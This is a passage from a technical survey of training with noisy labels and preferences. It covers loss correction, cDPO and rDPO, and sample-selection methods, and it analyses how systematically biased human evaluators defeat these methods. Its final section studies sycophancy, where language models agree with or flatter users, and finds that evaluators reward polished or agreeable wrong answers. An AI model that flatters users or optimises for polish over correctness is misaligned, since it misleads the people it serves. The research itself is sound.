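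For the grader from section 1, who accepts every right answer and three in ten wrong ones, e₁ is 0 and e₀ is 0.3. A "right" mark therefore keeps its ordinary loss, and a "wrong" mark gets (L₀ − 0.3L₁)/0.7. If the model makes the same prediction for ten wrong answers, the three that the grader passes add 3L₁ to the total loss, and the seven that the grader rejects add 10L₀ − 3L₁. The subtraction cancels the 3L₁ and leaves 10L₀, the same total as with clean labels.

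The correction is exact for every prediction, so it works for any family of rules. Logistic regression fails on Long and Servedio's four examples when 20% of the labels flip. After correction, its expected loss is the same as on clean labels, so it labels all four correctly. Their theorem does not apply because the corrected loss falls below zero and is no longer a convex potential.

The correction divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁, so it amplifies the loss more as the error rates rise. When both rates are 20%, the corrected loss for a "right" mark is 1.33L₁ − 0.33L₀. When both are 45%, it is 5.5L₁ − 4.5L₀, so a single mark can change the total loss a lot. Natarajan and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1.67 in the first case and 10 in the second. They tested the corrected logistic loss on Heart, a benchmark with only 270 examples. Accuracy was 83.0% with 20% of the labels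 flipped and 57.0% with 40% flipped, barely above the 56% from always predicting the more common class.

Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler correction for classification. If p(x) is the probability that an answer is right, the evaluator marks it "right" with probability

q(x) = (1 − e₁)p(x) + e₀(1 − p(x)).

The chance of a "right" mark exceeds (1 − e₁ + e₀)/2 exactly when p(x), the chance that the answer is right, exceeds one half. The correction therefore only has to move the threshold. For the grader who passes three in ten wrong answers, the right threshold is 65%. Plain training uses 50%, so it passes answers with as little as a 29% chance of being right. Developers can move the threshold to 65% by giving a weight of 0.65 to the mistake of passing an answer marked "wrong" and 0.35 to the mistake of rejecting one marked "right". The threshold depends only on the difference between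 the two error rates, so misestimating both by the same amount does no harm here.

### Forward correction

With more than two classes, backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of the transition matrix. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe this as going one step back in the noise process. They also propose a forward correction, which changes the predictions and leaves the loss alone:

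1. The network outputs a probability pᵢ for each true class i.
2. The transition matrix T turns these into predicted probabilities for the recorded labels. The probability of recorded label j is p₁T₁ⱼ + p₂T₂ⱼ + … + pₖTₖⱼ.
3. Ordinary cross-entropy compares these probabilities with the recorded label.
4. After training, the developer drops the matrix and uses the pᵢ.

For the same grader, suppose the network gives an answer a 10% chance of being right. The predicted chance of a "right" mark is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%. If the grader marks it "right", the loss is 0.99, compared with 2.30 for cross-entropy without the matrix. The mark affects the network's training less because this grader often passes wrong answers.

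The proof uses the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. The real frequencies of the recorded labels are the true class probabilities passed through T. If T has an inverse, only one set of class probabilities produces those frequencies, so the loss is lowest at the true ones. This guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction because it concerns only the best predictions and requires a network flexible enough to express them. But forward correction does not divide by a small number.

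Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on images. In the hardest setting, they gave 60% of the images in certain classes the label of a similar class, such as labeling trucks as automobiles, cats as dogs, and dogs as cats. In CIFAR-100 they did this to all 100 classes. The table gives test accuracies in percent, with and without knowledge of the true matrix.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | CIFAR-100 |
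|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean labels | 97.9 | 90.1 | 68.5 |
| Cross-entropy, noisy labels | 53.0 | 53.6 | 17.1 |
| Backward, true matrix | 93.0 | 74.3 | 36.8 |
| Forward, true matrix | 97.3 | 87.6 | 68.4 |
| Backward, estimated matrix | 67.4 | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 64.9 | 77.6 | 15.9 |

Most labels in the affected classes were wrong, yet forward correction with the true noise matrix recovered almost all of the accuracy. Symmetric losses cannot do this, because their guarantee requires the true class to be the most likely label in each row of that matrix. On CIFAR-10, the unhinged loss reached 60.0% and the sigmoid loss 61.8%. Forward correction can therefore work even when most labels in a class are wrong, provided that the developer knows which way the errors go and how often they occur.

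Backward correction performed much worse than forward correction, although both are exact with unlimited data. Patrini and colleagues suspect the numerical effects of inverting the matrix. The inverse can produce losses with no lower bound. If "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped 60% of the time, the corrected loss for the label "cat" is three times the loss for "dog" minus twice the loss for "cat", which falls without limit as the network's predicted probability of "cat" approaches zero.

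### Estimating the transition matrix

Developers rarely know the matrix in advance, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy labels alone. They first train a network on those labels without correction. For each class, they then look for a "perfect example" (or anchor point), an input that certainly belongs to the class. They choose the input that the network gives the highest probability of being labeled with that class, or one near the top of the ranking. They treat its true class as certain, so they use the network's probabilities for its possible recorded labels as that class's row of the matrix.

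Estimating the error matrix for loss correction assumes that a perfect example of each class exists and that the network predicts the recorded labels accurately. The method also assumes that every input in a class shares the same row of the matrix. In experiments, using an estimated matrix instead of the known one lowered accuracy by a median of 10 points.

The search for perfect examples also needs each label to be more common on its own class than on any other, although the correction itself does not. When 60% of cats are labelled "dog" and 60% of dogs are labelled "cat", the inputs most likely to be labelled "cat" are dogs. The search therefore picks a dog as the perfect cat and swaps the rows for cats and dogs. The other eight rows of the CIFAR-10 matrix come out right, so accuracy should be about 80% at best, and forward correction reached 77.6%. In CIFAR-100, labels flip around rings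 of five similar classes, so the search gets every row wrong. Patrini and colleagues attribute this failure to heavy noise and to having only 500 images per class, but the calculation suggests that more images would not have helped.

A developer can instead check a sample of labels against the truth and count the errors. Patrini and colleagues did this with Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs whose wrong labels arose naturally. They had both curated and noisy labels for 50,000 photographs. Forward correction with the matrix from that sample reached 69.8% accuracy when trained on the million noisy labels, compared with 68.9% for plain cross-entropy. Training on the 50,000 curated labels alone reached 75.2%, and using them to fine-tune the forward-corrected network reached 80.4%. In this test the trusted labels improved accuracy far more when used as training data than when used to estimate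 the matrix. The researchers acknowledge that a single matrix only approximates real errors.

The simplest option is to treat the error rates as settings and keep the values that score best in cross-validation on the noisy labels, as Natarajan and colleagues did in their experiments. When they gave their method rates that were wrong by 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy on six small benchmarks mostly stayed close to what it was with the true rates. But cross-validation on noisy labels measures agreement with the evaluator, so it cannot favour a model that disagrees with the evaluator for good reason.

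### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each recorded label with a target that gives a share 1 − s to the recorded class and spreads the remaining s equally over all K classes. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the recorded class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The network then trains with cross-entropy on this target.

If label i appears on a fraction qᵢ of the examples at some input, the average target there is

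(1 − s)qᵢ + s/K.

This increases with qᵢ, so smoothing keeps the labels in the same order. It makes the model less confident, but it can't correct a wrong majority label.

The same formula describes labels that flip at random, because smoothing gives the same average target as symmetric noise at the rate s(K − 1)/K. Smoothing therefore adds the average effect of random errors, while correction subtracts it. Smoothing can even introduce the failure that Long and Servedio found. If their four examples are labeled correctly but each target is smoothed to 80% for the right class and 20% for the other, the expected loss is the same as with 20% of the labels flipped, so logistic regression fails in the same way.

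For two classes and the logistic loss, smoothing and backward correction differ by little more than a sign. Let m be the margin, and let ε be the share that smoothing gives to the opposite label or, for correction, the error rate. Since log(1 + exp(m)) − log(1 + exp(−m)) = m, the losses are

- smoothed: log(1 + exp(−m)) + εm
- corrected: log(1 + exp(−m)) − (ε/(1 − 2ε))m

At ε = 0.2, smoothing adds 0.2m to the loss and correction subtracts 0.33m. Smoothing therefore penalises large margins, while correction rewards them to make up for the confidence lost to random errors. Suppose that evaluator R, who errs at random on 20% of answers, marks many copies of the same right answer. Plain training gives the answer an 80% probability of being right, smoothing gives 68% and correction gives 100%, so all three classify it as right.

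Smoothing can still help under random noise, because large networks can memorise individual wrong marks, as section 1 noted. Under the plain logistic loss, such a network lowers the loss by pushing the score of a wrongly marked answer ever further in the wrong direction. The smoothed loss has a minimum at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, so a wrong mark stops pushing the score further once it reaches that margin. Under the corrected loss, every mark, right or wrong, keeps pushing with a strength of at least ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 for the same ε. Correction is exact on average, but a network that memorises individual marks doesn't average them. Smoothing does not recover the true probabilities, but it limits how far any one mark can push a score.

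### cDPO and rDPO

Preference training has a version of each method. Let m now be the lead in reward that the model gives to the answer the evaluator chose, and let L(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, smooths the labels:

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m).

Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced, applies backward correction:

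[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Here ε is the probability that a preference label flips, which is the same for every pair. Under class-conditional noise, one rate is enough if the two answers appear in random order (see section 2).

Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO from what is in effect forward correction. If labels flip with probability ε, the probability of the recorded choice is (1 − ε) times the model's probability for that choice plus ε times its probability for the opposite choice. The forward-corrected loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. By Jensen's inequality, the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the forward-corrected loss, but the two have different minima. Chowdhury and colleagues reject both because neither is an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss. By Patrini and colleagues' theorem, however, the forward-corrected loss has the same minimiser as the DPO loss on unflipped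 labels, if the model is flexible enough.

If the better answer in a pair has a true lead of 2 points, evaluators prefer it 88% of the time. If 20% of the labels then flip, the recorded preference falls to 73%. With unlimited data, DPO estimates the lead at 0.99, cDPO at 0.56 and rDPO at 2. All three rank the answers correctly, but they differ in how far they move the language model towards the better answer.

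Restoring the full lead takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models and if the original model's answers are varied enough, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean ones. Angluin and Laird found the same factor for classification. At a flip rate of 40%, it equals 25.

In their first experiment, a small language model, GPT-2 large, completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward for a positive review. The researchers made 10,000 preference labels from the classifier's scores and flipped 40% of them at random. They trained reward models with the plain, smoothed and corrected losses, then used each to train the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the mean reward after training.

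| Training | Plain loss, clean labels | Plain loss, 40% flipped | Smoothed loss, 40% flipped | Corrected loss, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Correction performed best both times, and smoothing helped only the reward model. These conditions favour correction, since the flips were random, the researchers knew their rate, and the task was easy enough that a model trained on clean labels scored 0.99.

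The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, whose error rate is unknown. The researchers tried error rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best agreement with held-out preference labels. Another language model then judged the trained models' answers against the answers annotators had chosen. For a seven-billion-parameter model, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model's by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%.

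Nishimori and colleagues' comparison, described in section 2, did not reproduce this advantage. The evidence for correcting real preference data is therefore thin and conflicting. More recent work has moved away from assuming a single error rate for all pairs. *RE-PO* uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and refitting the model.

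Both formulas also change the result when the errors are not random. The evaluator from section 1 prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain right one 73% of the time, so DPO learns a lead of 1 point for the polished answer. If the developer assumes a 20% flip rate, cDPO reduces that lead to 0.57 and rDPO raises it to 2.04. Loss correction removes the evaluator's minority choices as if they were random errors, but here those choices were right.

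### Evaluator B with exactly the right rates

Evaluator B, who passes every right answer and every polished wrong one, is the most favorable case for loss correction under systematic bias. Suppose the developer has checked B's marks against the truth and knows the class-level error rates exactly. Then e₁ is 0 and e₀ is 0.444, as in section 1's transition matrix for B. Natarajan and colleagues require only that the two rates sum to less than 1, and these do.

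Correction recovers the probability that an answer is right by solving the formula for q(x), which gives

p(x) = (q(x) − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

The table applies this to B's marks and also shows what smoothing does with ε = 0.2.

| Group | Answers | Truly right | B marks "right" | Smoothed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right | 250 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Plain, wrong | 250 | 0% | 0% | 20% | −80% |
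| Polished, right | 300 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Polished, wrong | 200 | 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Loss correction by inversion labels all 200 polished wrong answers "right" with full confidence, and label smoothing does so with 80% confidence. Forward correction cannot output a negative probability, so it gives the plain wrong answers a 0% probability of being right. It otherwise gives the same results as inversion.

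The corrected figures for wrong answers are right on average, because 200 answers at 100% and 250 at −80% average to 0%, the true figure. But the proof of unbiasedness, applied to a whole class, needs errors that are unrelated to the model's predictions. A model that can detect polish can predict differently for the two groups, and then the corrected figures no longer cancel out. If the corrected loss counts mistakes, the rule "pass the correct answers" scores 0, which is accurate. The rule "pass anything correct or polished" scores −200, although it really makes 200 mistakes, so training favors it.

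Estimating the matrix from B's marks alone would hide the problem. The search for perfect examples picks the answers most certain to be marked "right" and those most certain to be marked "wrong", and they get those marks 100% of the time. The estimated matrix therefore shows no marking errors, and the corrected loss is the same as the plain loss.

Knowing the class-level rates does help against a milder bias. Suppose B passes only a fraction f of the polished wrong answers. Then e₀ is 0.444f, and correction raises the threshold for passing an answer from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.222f. The learner rejects the polished wrong answers as long as f is below this threshold, which holds up to about f = 64%, whereas plain training and symmetric losses fail above 50%.

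Even separate error rates for each kind of answer would not be enough in the original case. Menon and colleagues prove that the formula for p(x) still holds when both rates vary with the input, as long as they add up to less than 1 at every input. For B's polished answers, e₀ is 1 and e₁ is 0, so the formula gives 0/0. B marks every polished answer "right", so the mark carries no information about the intended label.

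## Can training find and drop the wrong labels?

Loss correction adjusts every label in a class in the same way, whether the label is right or wrong. Sample selection instead looks for the wrong labels one by one and removes them. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly on all the labels.
2. Compute each example's loss under the current network.
3. Keep the examples with the lowest losses and set the others aside.
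4. Train further on the kept examples, then return to step 2.

An example has a high loss when the network gives its recorded label a low probability, so the procedure drops labels that contradict what the network has learned so far. This works only if the network has learned the intended rule by then. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) justify this assumption in *Co-teaching* by observing that deep networks learn "clean and easy" patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. Random errors follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

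### Co-teaching

A single network that picks its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. If it picks a mislabeled example early on, training on that example lowers its loss, which makes the network more likely to pick it again. Co-teaching uses two networks that start from different random weights. In each batch of 128 examples, each network picks the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains on them. Han and colleagues expect the two networks to make different mistakes and so to filter out some of each other's.

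The developer has to decide how many examples to drop. Han and colleagues assume that the noise rate is known. They keep every example at first, then reduce the share they keep to one minus the noise rate over ten passes through the data. With 45% noise, each network ends up choosing about 70 of the 128 examples in a batch.

On CIFAR-10, with 45% of each class's labels moved to one other class, ordinary training reached 49.5% accuracy, co-teaching 72.6%, and forward correction with an estimated transition matrix only 6.6%. Co-teaching's accuracy depended heavily on how many examples it dropped. On handwritten digits with the same kind of noise, accuracy was 66.7% when the networks dropped half as many examples as there were wrong labels, 87.6% when they dropped the same number, 97.9% at 1.25 times as many and 69.5% at 1.5 times.

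Han and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future work. All their label errors depend only on the true class.

### DivideMix

DivideMix (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) does not need the noise rate. After a warm-up on all the labels, it fits two bell curves to the distribution of losses, one for low losses and one for high losses. Examples with at least a 0.5 probability of belonging to the low-loss curve count as clean. DivideMix trains two networks, and each one uses the split that the other produced.

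DivideMix keeps the suspect examples in the training set but discards their labels. It gives each one a new label by averaging the two networks' predictions and sharpening the result towards the most likely class. For the labels it keeps, it adds w times the recorded label to (1 − w) times the network's own prediction, then sharpens the result. If w is 0.8 and the network gives the recorded label a probability of 50%, the target for that label is 90% before sharpening.

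This split assumes that the losses of right and wrong labels form two separate groups. Li and colleagues found that class-conditional noise can break this assumption. When they changed 40% of the labels to similar classes, such as deer to horse, the network learned the wrong labels during the warm-up. Most losses were then close to zero, so the two curves could not separate right labels from wrong ones. Li and colleagues solved this by penalising confident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out again.

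Mistakes in the split can also build up. *SemiNLL* (2020) points out that DivideMix splits the data only once per pass, so a wrongly kept label influences training for the whole pass. The paper's variant, DivideMix+, splits each small batch just before training on it.

### A sieve for input-dependent errors

*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents CORES², a method designed for label errors that depend on the input. It changes both the loss and the rule for dropping examples.

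The loss is the cross-entropy on the given label minus β times the average cross-entropy over all labels, weighted by how common each label is in the data. The subtraction rewards confident predictions, because a confident prediction has a very large loss on the labels it rules out. Hao Cheng and colleagues argue that fitting wrong labels makes a network less confident, so rewarding confidence discourages the network from fitting them. If β is 1 and all labels are equally common, this is the symmetrised cross-entropy from section 2.

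CORES² keeps an example if the loss on its recorded label is lower than the average loss over all K labels for the same input. This means the recorded label's predicted probability must exceed the geometric mean of the K predicted probabilities. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, 1/K, so a correct label is always kept if the network gives it a higher probability than random guessing would. Each example has its own threshold, and the developer does not need to know the noise rate. With two classes, the rule keeps exactly those labels that match the network's current prediction.

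The guarantee for CORES² requires that each input have only one correct label, and that this label be more likely to be recorded than any other. β must also lie within a range that depends on the error rates, and with extreme noise at some inputs there may be no suitable β. Under these conditions, the new loss has the same minimiser as cross-entropy on clean labels. With unlimited model capacity and enough examples, the sieve then separates right and wrong labels perfectly.

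The condition on the recorded labels is the same as in section 1, and under it plain training with unlimited data also finds the intended rule. CORES² can therefore help mainly when data are limited and a network would otherwise memorise wrong labels. In such a test, with input-dependent errors in 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, CORES² reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for plain cross-entropy and 34.6% for co-teaching. Hao Cheng and colleagues conclude that selecting low-loss examples works well only if the errors do not depend on the input.

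### Evaluator B's errors can look clean

Evaluator R errs at random, so the rule "pass the correct answers" matches 80% of R's marks, while "pass the polished answers" matches only 53%. A network that learns the stronger pattern first learns the intended rule, and R's roughly 200 errors then stand out by their high losses.

Evaluator B's marks again match correctness 80% of the time, but they now match polish 75% of the time and the rule "pass anything correct or polished" every time. A network that learns this rule has a low loss on every example without memorising any labels.

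Suppose a network trains briefly on B's 1,000 marks and learns one simple rule, which it follows with 90% confidence. Its loss is 0.11 on marks that agree with the rule and 2.30 on marks that contradict it. The developer knows that 20% of the marks are wrong and drops the 200 examples with the highest losses. Whether this removes the wrong marks depends on which rule the network learned.

| Rule learned first | Marks with high loss | Examples dropped | Wrong marks among the 800 kept |
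|---|---|---|---|
| Pass correct answers | 200 polished wrong answers | All 200 wrong marks | 0 |
| Pass polished answers | 250 plain right answers | 200 right marks | 200 (25%) |
| Pass anything correct or polished | None | An arbitrary 200 | About 160 (20%) |

Selection works as intended if the network learns correctness first. If it learns polish first, selection removes only correct marks. The polish rule then matches 94% of the remaining marks and the correctness rule only 75%, so the next round of training pushes the network further towards polish.

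Relabelling suspect examples instead of dropping them helps if the model learns correctness first, but does harm if it learns polish first. In the first case, dropping the 200 wrongly marked answers leaves 800 examples with no polished wrong answers, so the rule "pass anything correct or polished" fits them as perfectly as the correctness rule does. DivideMix would keep the 200 answers and relabel them "wrong", which rules out the "correct or polished" rule. In the second case, DivideMix would relabel the 250 plain right answers as "wrong". This would raise the number of mistaken labels from 200 to 450, and the polish rule would fit all of them.

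A second network is unlikely to help, because both networks train on the same marks and would probably find the same rule easiest to learn. Selection therefore favours the easier rule, even if it is not the intended one. When the questions are hard, a network could well learn to reward polish before correctness, because polish shows in an answer's wording and layout, while checking correctness may mean working through a calculation or a proof. Han and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because their label errors depend on no feature of the image except its class.

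### RIME and preferences about robots

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies selection to preference labels for robot control. An evaluator compares two short clips of a simulated robot, and a reward model learns from the choices. RIME drops labels with a high loss. It also reverses labels whose loss exceeds 6.9, meaning the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below one in a thousand.

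Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives the better clip a probability of at least exp(−ρ) and the other clip at most 1 − exp(−ρ). A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least −log(1 − exp(−ρ)), or roughly −log ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. If ρ is 0.1, every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35, so dropping labels with a loss above a threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 removes all the wrong labels and keeps all the correct ones.

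However, this assumes that the reward model already agrees with all the correct labels. When the network has learned polish first from B's marks, some correct marks have a loss of 2.30. The formula then guarantees only that wrong marks have a loss of at least 0.11, which is the loss B's wrong marks have.

RIME also loosens the threshold early in training, when the reward model is least reliable, and pretrains the reward model on a signal that rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states. In most experiments, a program with a known reward function supplied the preferences, and the researchers flipped some of them at random. The table shows success rates in percent on two tasks with 30% of the labels flipped. PEBBLE is the ordinary training method that all the others build on.

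| Method | Pressing a button | Using a hammer |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| Label smoothing | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 71.2 | 17.8 |
| Dropping a preset share of high-loss labels | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | 80.0 | 58.5 |

Selection did best, although results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for RIME on the hammer task was 42 points).

One of the programs consistently gave more weight to the end of each clip than to the beginning. On a walking task, RIME scored 952 with this biased evaluator and 959 with an unbiased one, while PEBBLE scored 763 and 877. On a harder task with a four-legged robot, neither method did worse with the biased evaluator. The bias was probably mild, because a clip that ends well has usually gone well throughout.

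Jie Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to judge clips of a robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 preferences were counted as errors, but RIME still trained the robot to do several backflips in a row and performed much better than PEBBLE. A preference counted as an error if it disagreed with a reward function that experts had written by hand, even if it reflected a different but reasonable idea of a good backflip.

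### How noisy are public preference data?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* applies label selection to language models with a method called SelectiveRM. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one collection to another with the smallest total difference between matched items. SelectiveRM matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. The difference is small if the two answers are similar in meaning, as measured by a fixed language model, and the label agrees with the prediction. SelectiveRM makes only a set share of the matches, those with the smallest differences, and ignores the remaining labels.

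This method drops labels that contradict the predictions for similar answers. The paper proves that the true loss on the kept examples is at most the matching cost plus a term that grows with the number of wrong labels kept. B gives similar polished answers the same mark, so the matching cost could be close to zero with all 200 errors still in the data, and only the second term would reflect them. The paper acknowledges that the method may fail if errors imitate the regularities of clean data, which it describes as an adversarial scenario, but B's errors imitate them without an adversary.

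The paper motivates SelectiveRM with noise that depends on the input, but tests it on labels flipped at rates that depend only on the class. With 20% of labels flipped in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, compared with 0.080 for co-teaching.

To decide how many labels to ignore, SelectiveRM needs an estimate of the noise. The paper gives these estimates for five public data sets:

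| Data set | Source of labels | Labels | Flagged as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The figures come from Cleanlab, a software library for confident learning, which flags a label as wrong when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. The paper does not describe this classifier and reports no human check of the flagged labels, so the figure for HH-RLHF does not show that people would reject 39% of its labels.

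The estimates measure how predictable the labels are. If a classifier could recognise both correctness and polish, it would predict all of B's marks and estimate 0% noise. For R it would estimate about 20%, although both evaluators are 80% accurate. A low estimate therefore can't rule out systematic bias.

High estimates don't necessarily mean the evaluators were careless, either. A classifier that could not predict the labels at all would mismatch about half of them, which is close to the figure for SHP. Near ties also produce unpredictable labels, as in Aouad and colleagues' simulation. And if the classifier scored each answer on its own, as the paper's reward models do, a poor answer that beat an even worse one would look mislabelled. Chowdhury and colleagues' best-fitting error rate for HH-RLHF was only 10%.

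SelectiveRM's tests use the three data sets with low estimates and treat their original labels as the truth. A language model wrote UltraFeedback's labels, so the tests count any consistent bias of that model as correct.

### Honest minority judgements

Filters that drop high-loss labels can also remove sincere minority judgements. Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, and 30% sincerely prefer the brief one. A reward model that fits these labels gives the detailed answer a 70% chance of winning. The loss is 0.36 on each majority label and 1.20 on each minority label, so dropping the 30% of labels with the highest loss removes every minority label. The remaining labels are unanimous, so further training keeps raising the detailed answer's lead in reward, which was 0.85 points before filtering. The losses would be the same if the 30% had been careless rather than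 sincere.

Whether this does harm depends on what the labels are meant to capture. If developers want to know which answer most people prefer, the filter leaves the ranking unchanged and only exaggerates the size of the majority. If they want the model to serve people who prefer brief answers, or to express how divided opinion is, the filter removes the information they need.

The evaluators in the minority may also be right. Suppose that one evaluator in five checks polished answers carefully and the other four behave like B. Of the 200 polished wrong answers, 160 are now marked "right" and 40 "wrong". A network that fits these marks gives such answers an 80% probability of being right, so the 40 correct marks each have a loss of 1.61 and the 160 wrong ones a loss of 0.22. The sieve in CORES² would drop exactly the 40 correct marks, because they disagree with the network's prediction. Every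 polished wrong answer left in the training data would then be marked "right".

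## What kinds of errors do human evaluators of AI answers make?

Evaluators R and B are invented, but real people who judge AI text make both kinds of errors. Which errors they make matters because the methods so far rely on one or more of four assumptions:

- The chance of error does not depend on the particular input. Loss correction with a single transition matrix needs this.
- The local error rate is below one half at every input. Plain training, symmetric losses and the CORES² sieve need this.
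- The errors have no common direction, such as towards longer answers. Sample selection needs this.
- Evaluators err independently of each other. Majority voting needs this.

### Slips, disagreement and shared misjudgement

People use the word "noise" for three different things. A slip is a mistake that the evaluator would correct on a second look, such as clicking the wrong button or skipping a sentence. Disagreement arises when evaluators want different things from an answer, and a second look doesn't change their minds. In a shared misjudgement, most evaluators reach the same wrong conclusion, perhaps because the answer sounds authoritative and they have no time to check it.

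The recorded labels can look the same for slips, shared misjudgements and sincere disagreement, as section 4 showed for sample selection. Like sample selection, symmetric losses and loss correction usually favour the majority label. That is correct for slips, the errors all these methods were built for, but not for shared misjudgements. For sincere disagreement, it depends on whose preferences the developers want to capture.

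Disagreement between evaluators often follows a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews studies in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced what they labelled as toxic language. It also cites work in which models that kept each annotator's view separate did better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes.

### Confident answers hide factual errors

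Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge 900 answers, which were summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions. One group marked each answer for ten types of error, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

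Few of the workers' errors came from inattention. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that the same model had written for a different prompt, and workers rated these lower than the answer beside them over 97% of the time. The workers also agreed fairly well. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.94 on refusals but only 0.64 on factual errors, which take more effort to check. The attention check also showed that a bad impression of an answer can affect how workers rate its other qualities. They marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

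In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves and compared their error counts with the crowdworkers'. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but more by the workers' count. The researchers treated their own labels as correct, but concede that these may be biased.

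This error depends on the input and has a common direction, so it breaks two of the four assumptions. It may also break the fourth, since every evaluator reads the same confident wording. The study reports error rates for groups of answers, so it does not show whether most evaluators would accept a given wrong answer.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether evaluators reward it, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the evaluators' choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter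 preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

A shift of that size matters only in close comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, moving from 50% to 56% takes a reward lead of 0.24 points. An answer that would otherwise win 73% of the time still wins 68% when its rival gets a 0.24-point bonus. If agreement with the user is the only bias, the local error rate exceeds one half only where the better answer would otherwise win less than 56% of the time.

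The same researchers also tested crowdworkers on 266 misconceptions. For each one, five workers chose between an answer that corrected a user who had stated the misconception and one that convincingly agreed. Each agreeing answer was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They did not hold these misconceptions themselves, and people who did might have chosen differently.

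More recent evidence suggests that the effect is smaller and less general than the early work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The study used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 to 6, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. This grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer, in percent of pairs. The last column leaves out ties.

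| Data set | Evaluators | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers who imagine being the user | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 59 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 59 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 52 |

Part of this preference for agreeable answers is justified. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The data sets differ most on invalid claims about morality or relationships, where this margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

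A margin of 23.4 points means that the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the pairs in which the two answers differed in agreeableness, however many ties there were. This is the clearest sign in ordinary preference data that a majority of evaluators may be wrong on a recognisable kind of input. It is not proof, because two different models usually wrote the answers in a Chatbot Arena pair, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways. A higher agreeableness score can also simply mean that the answer corrected the user more gently.

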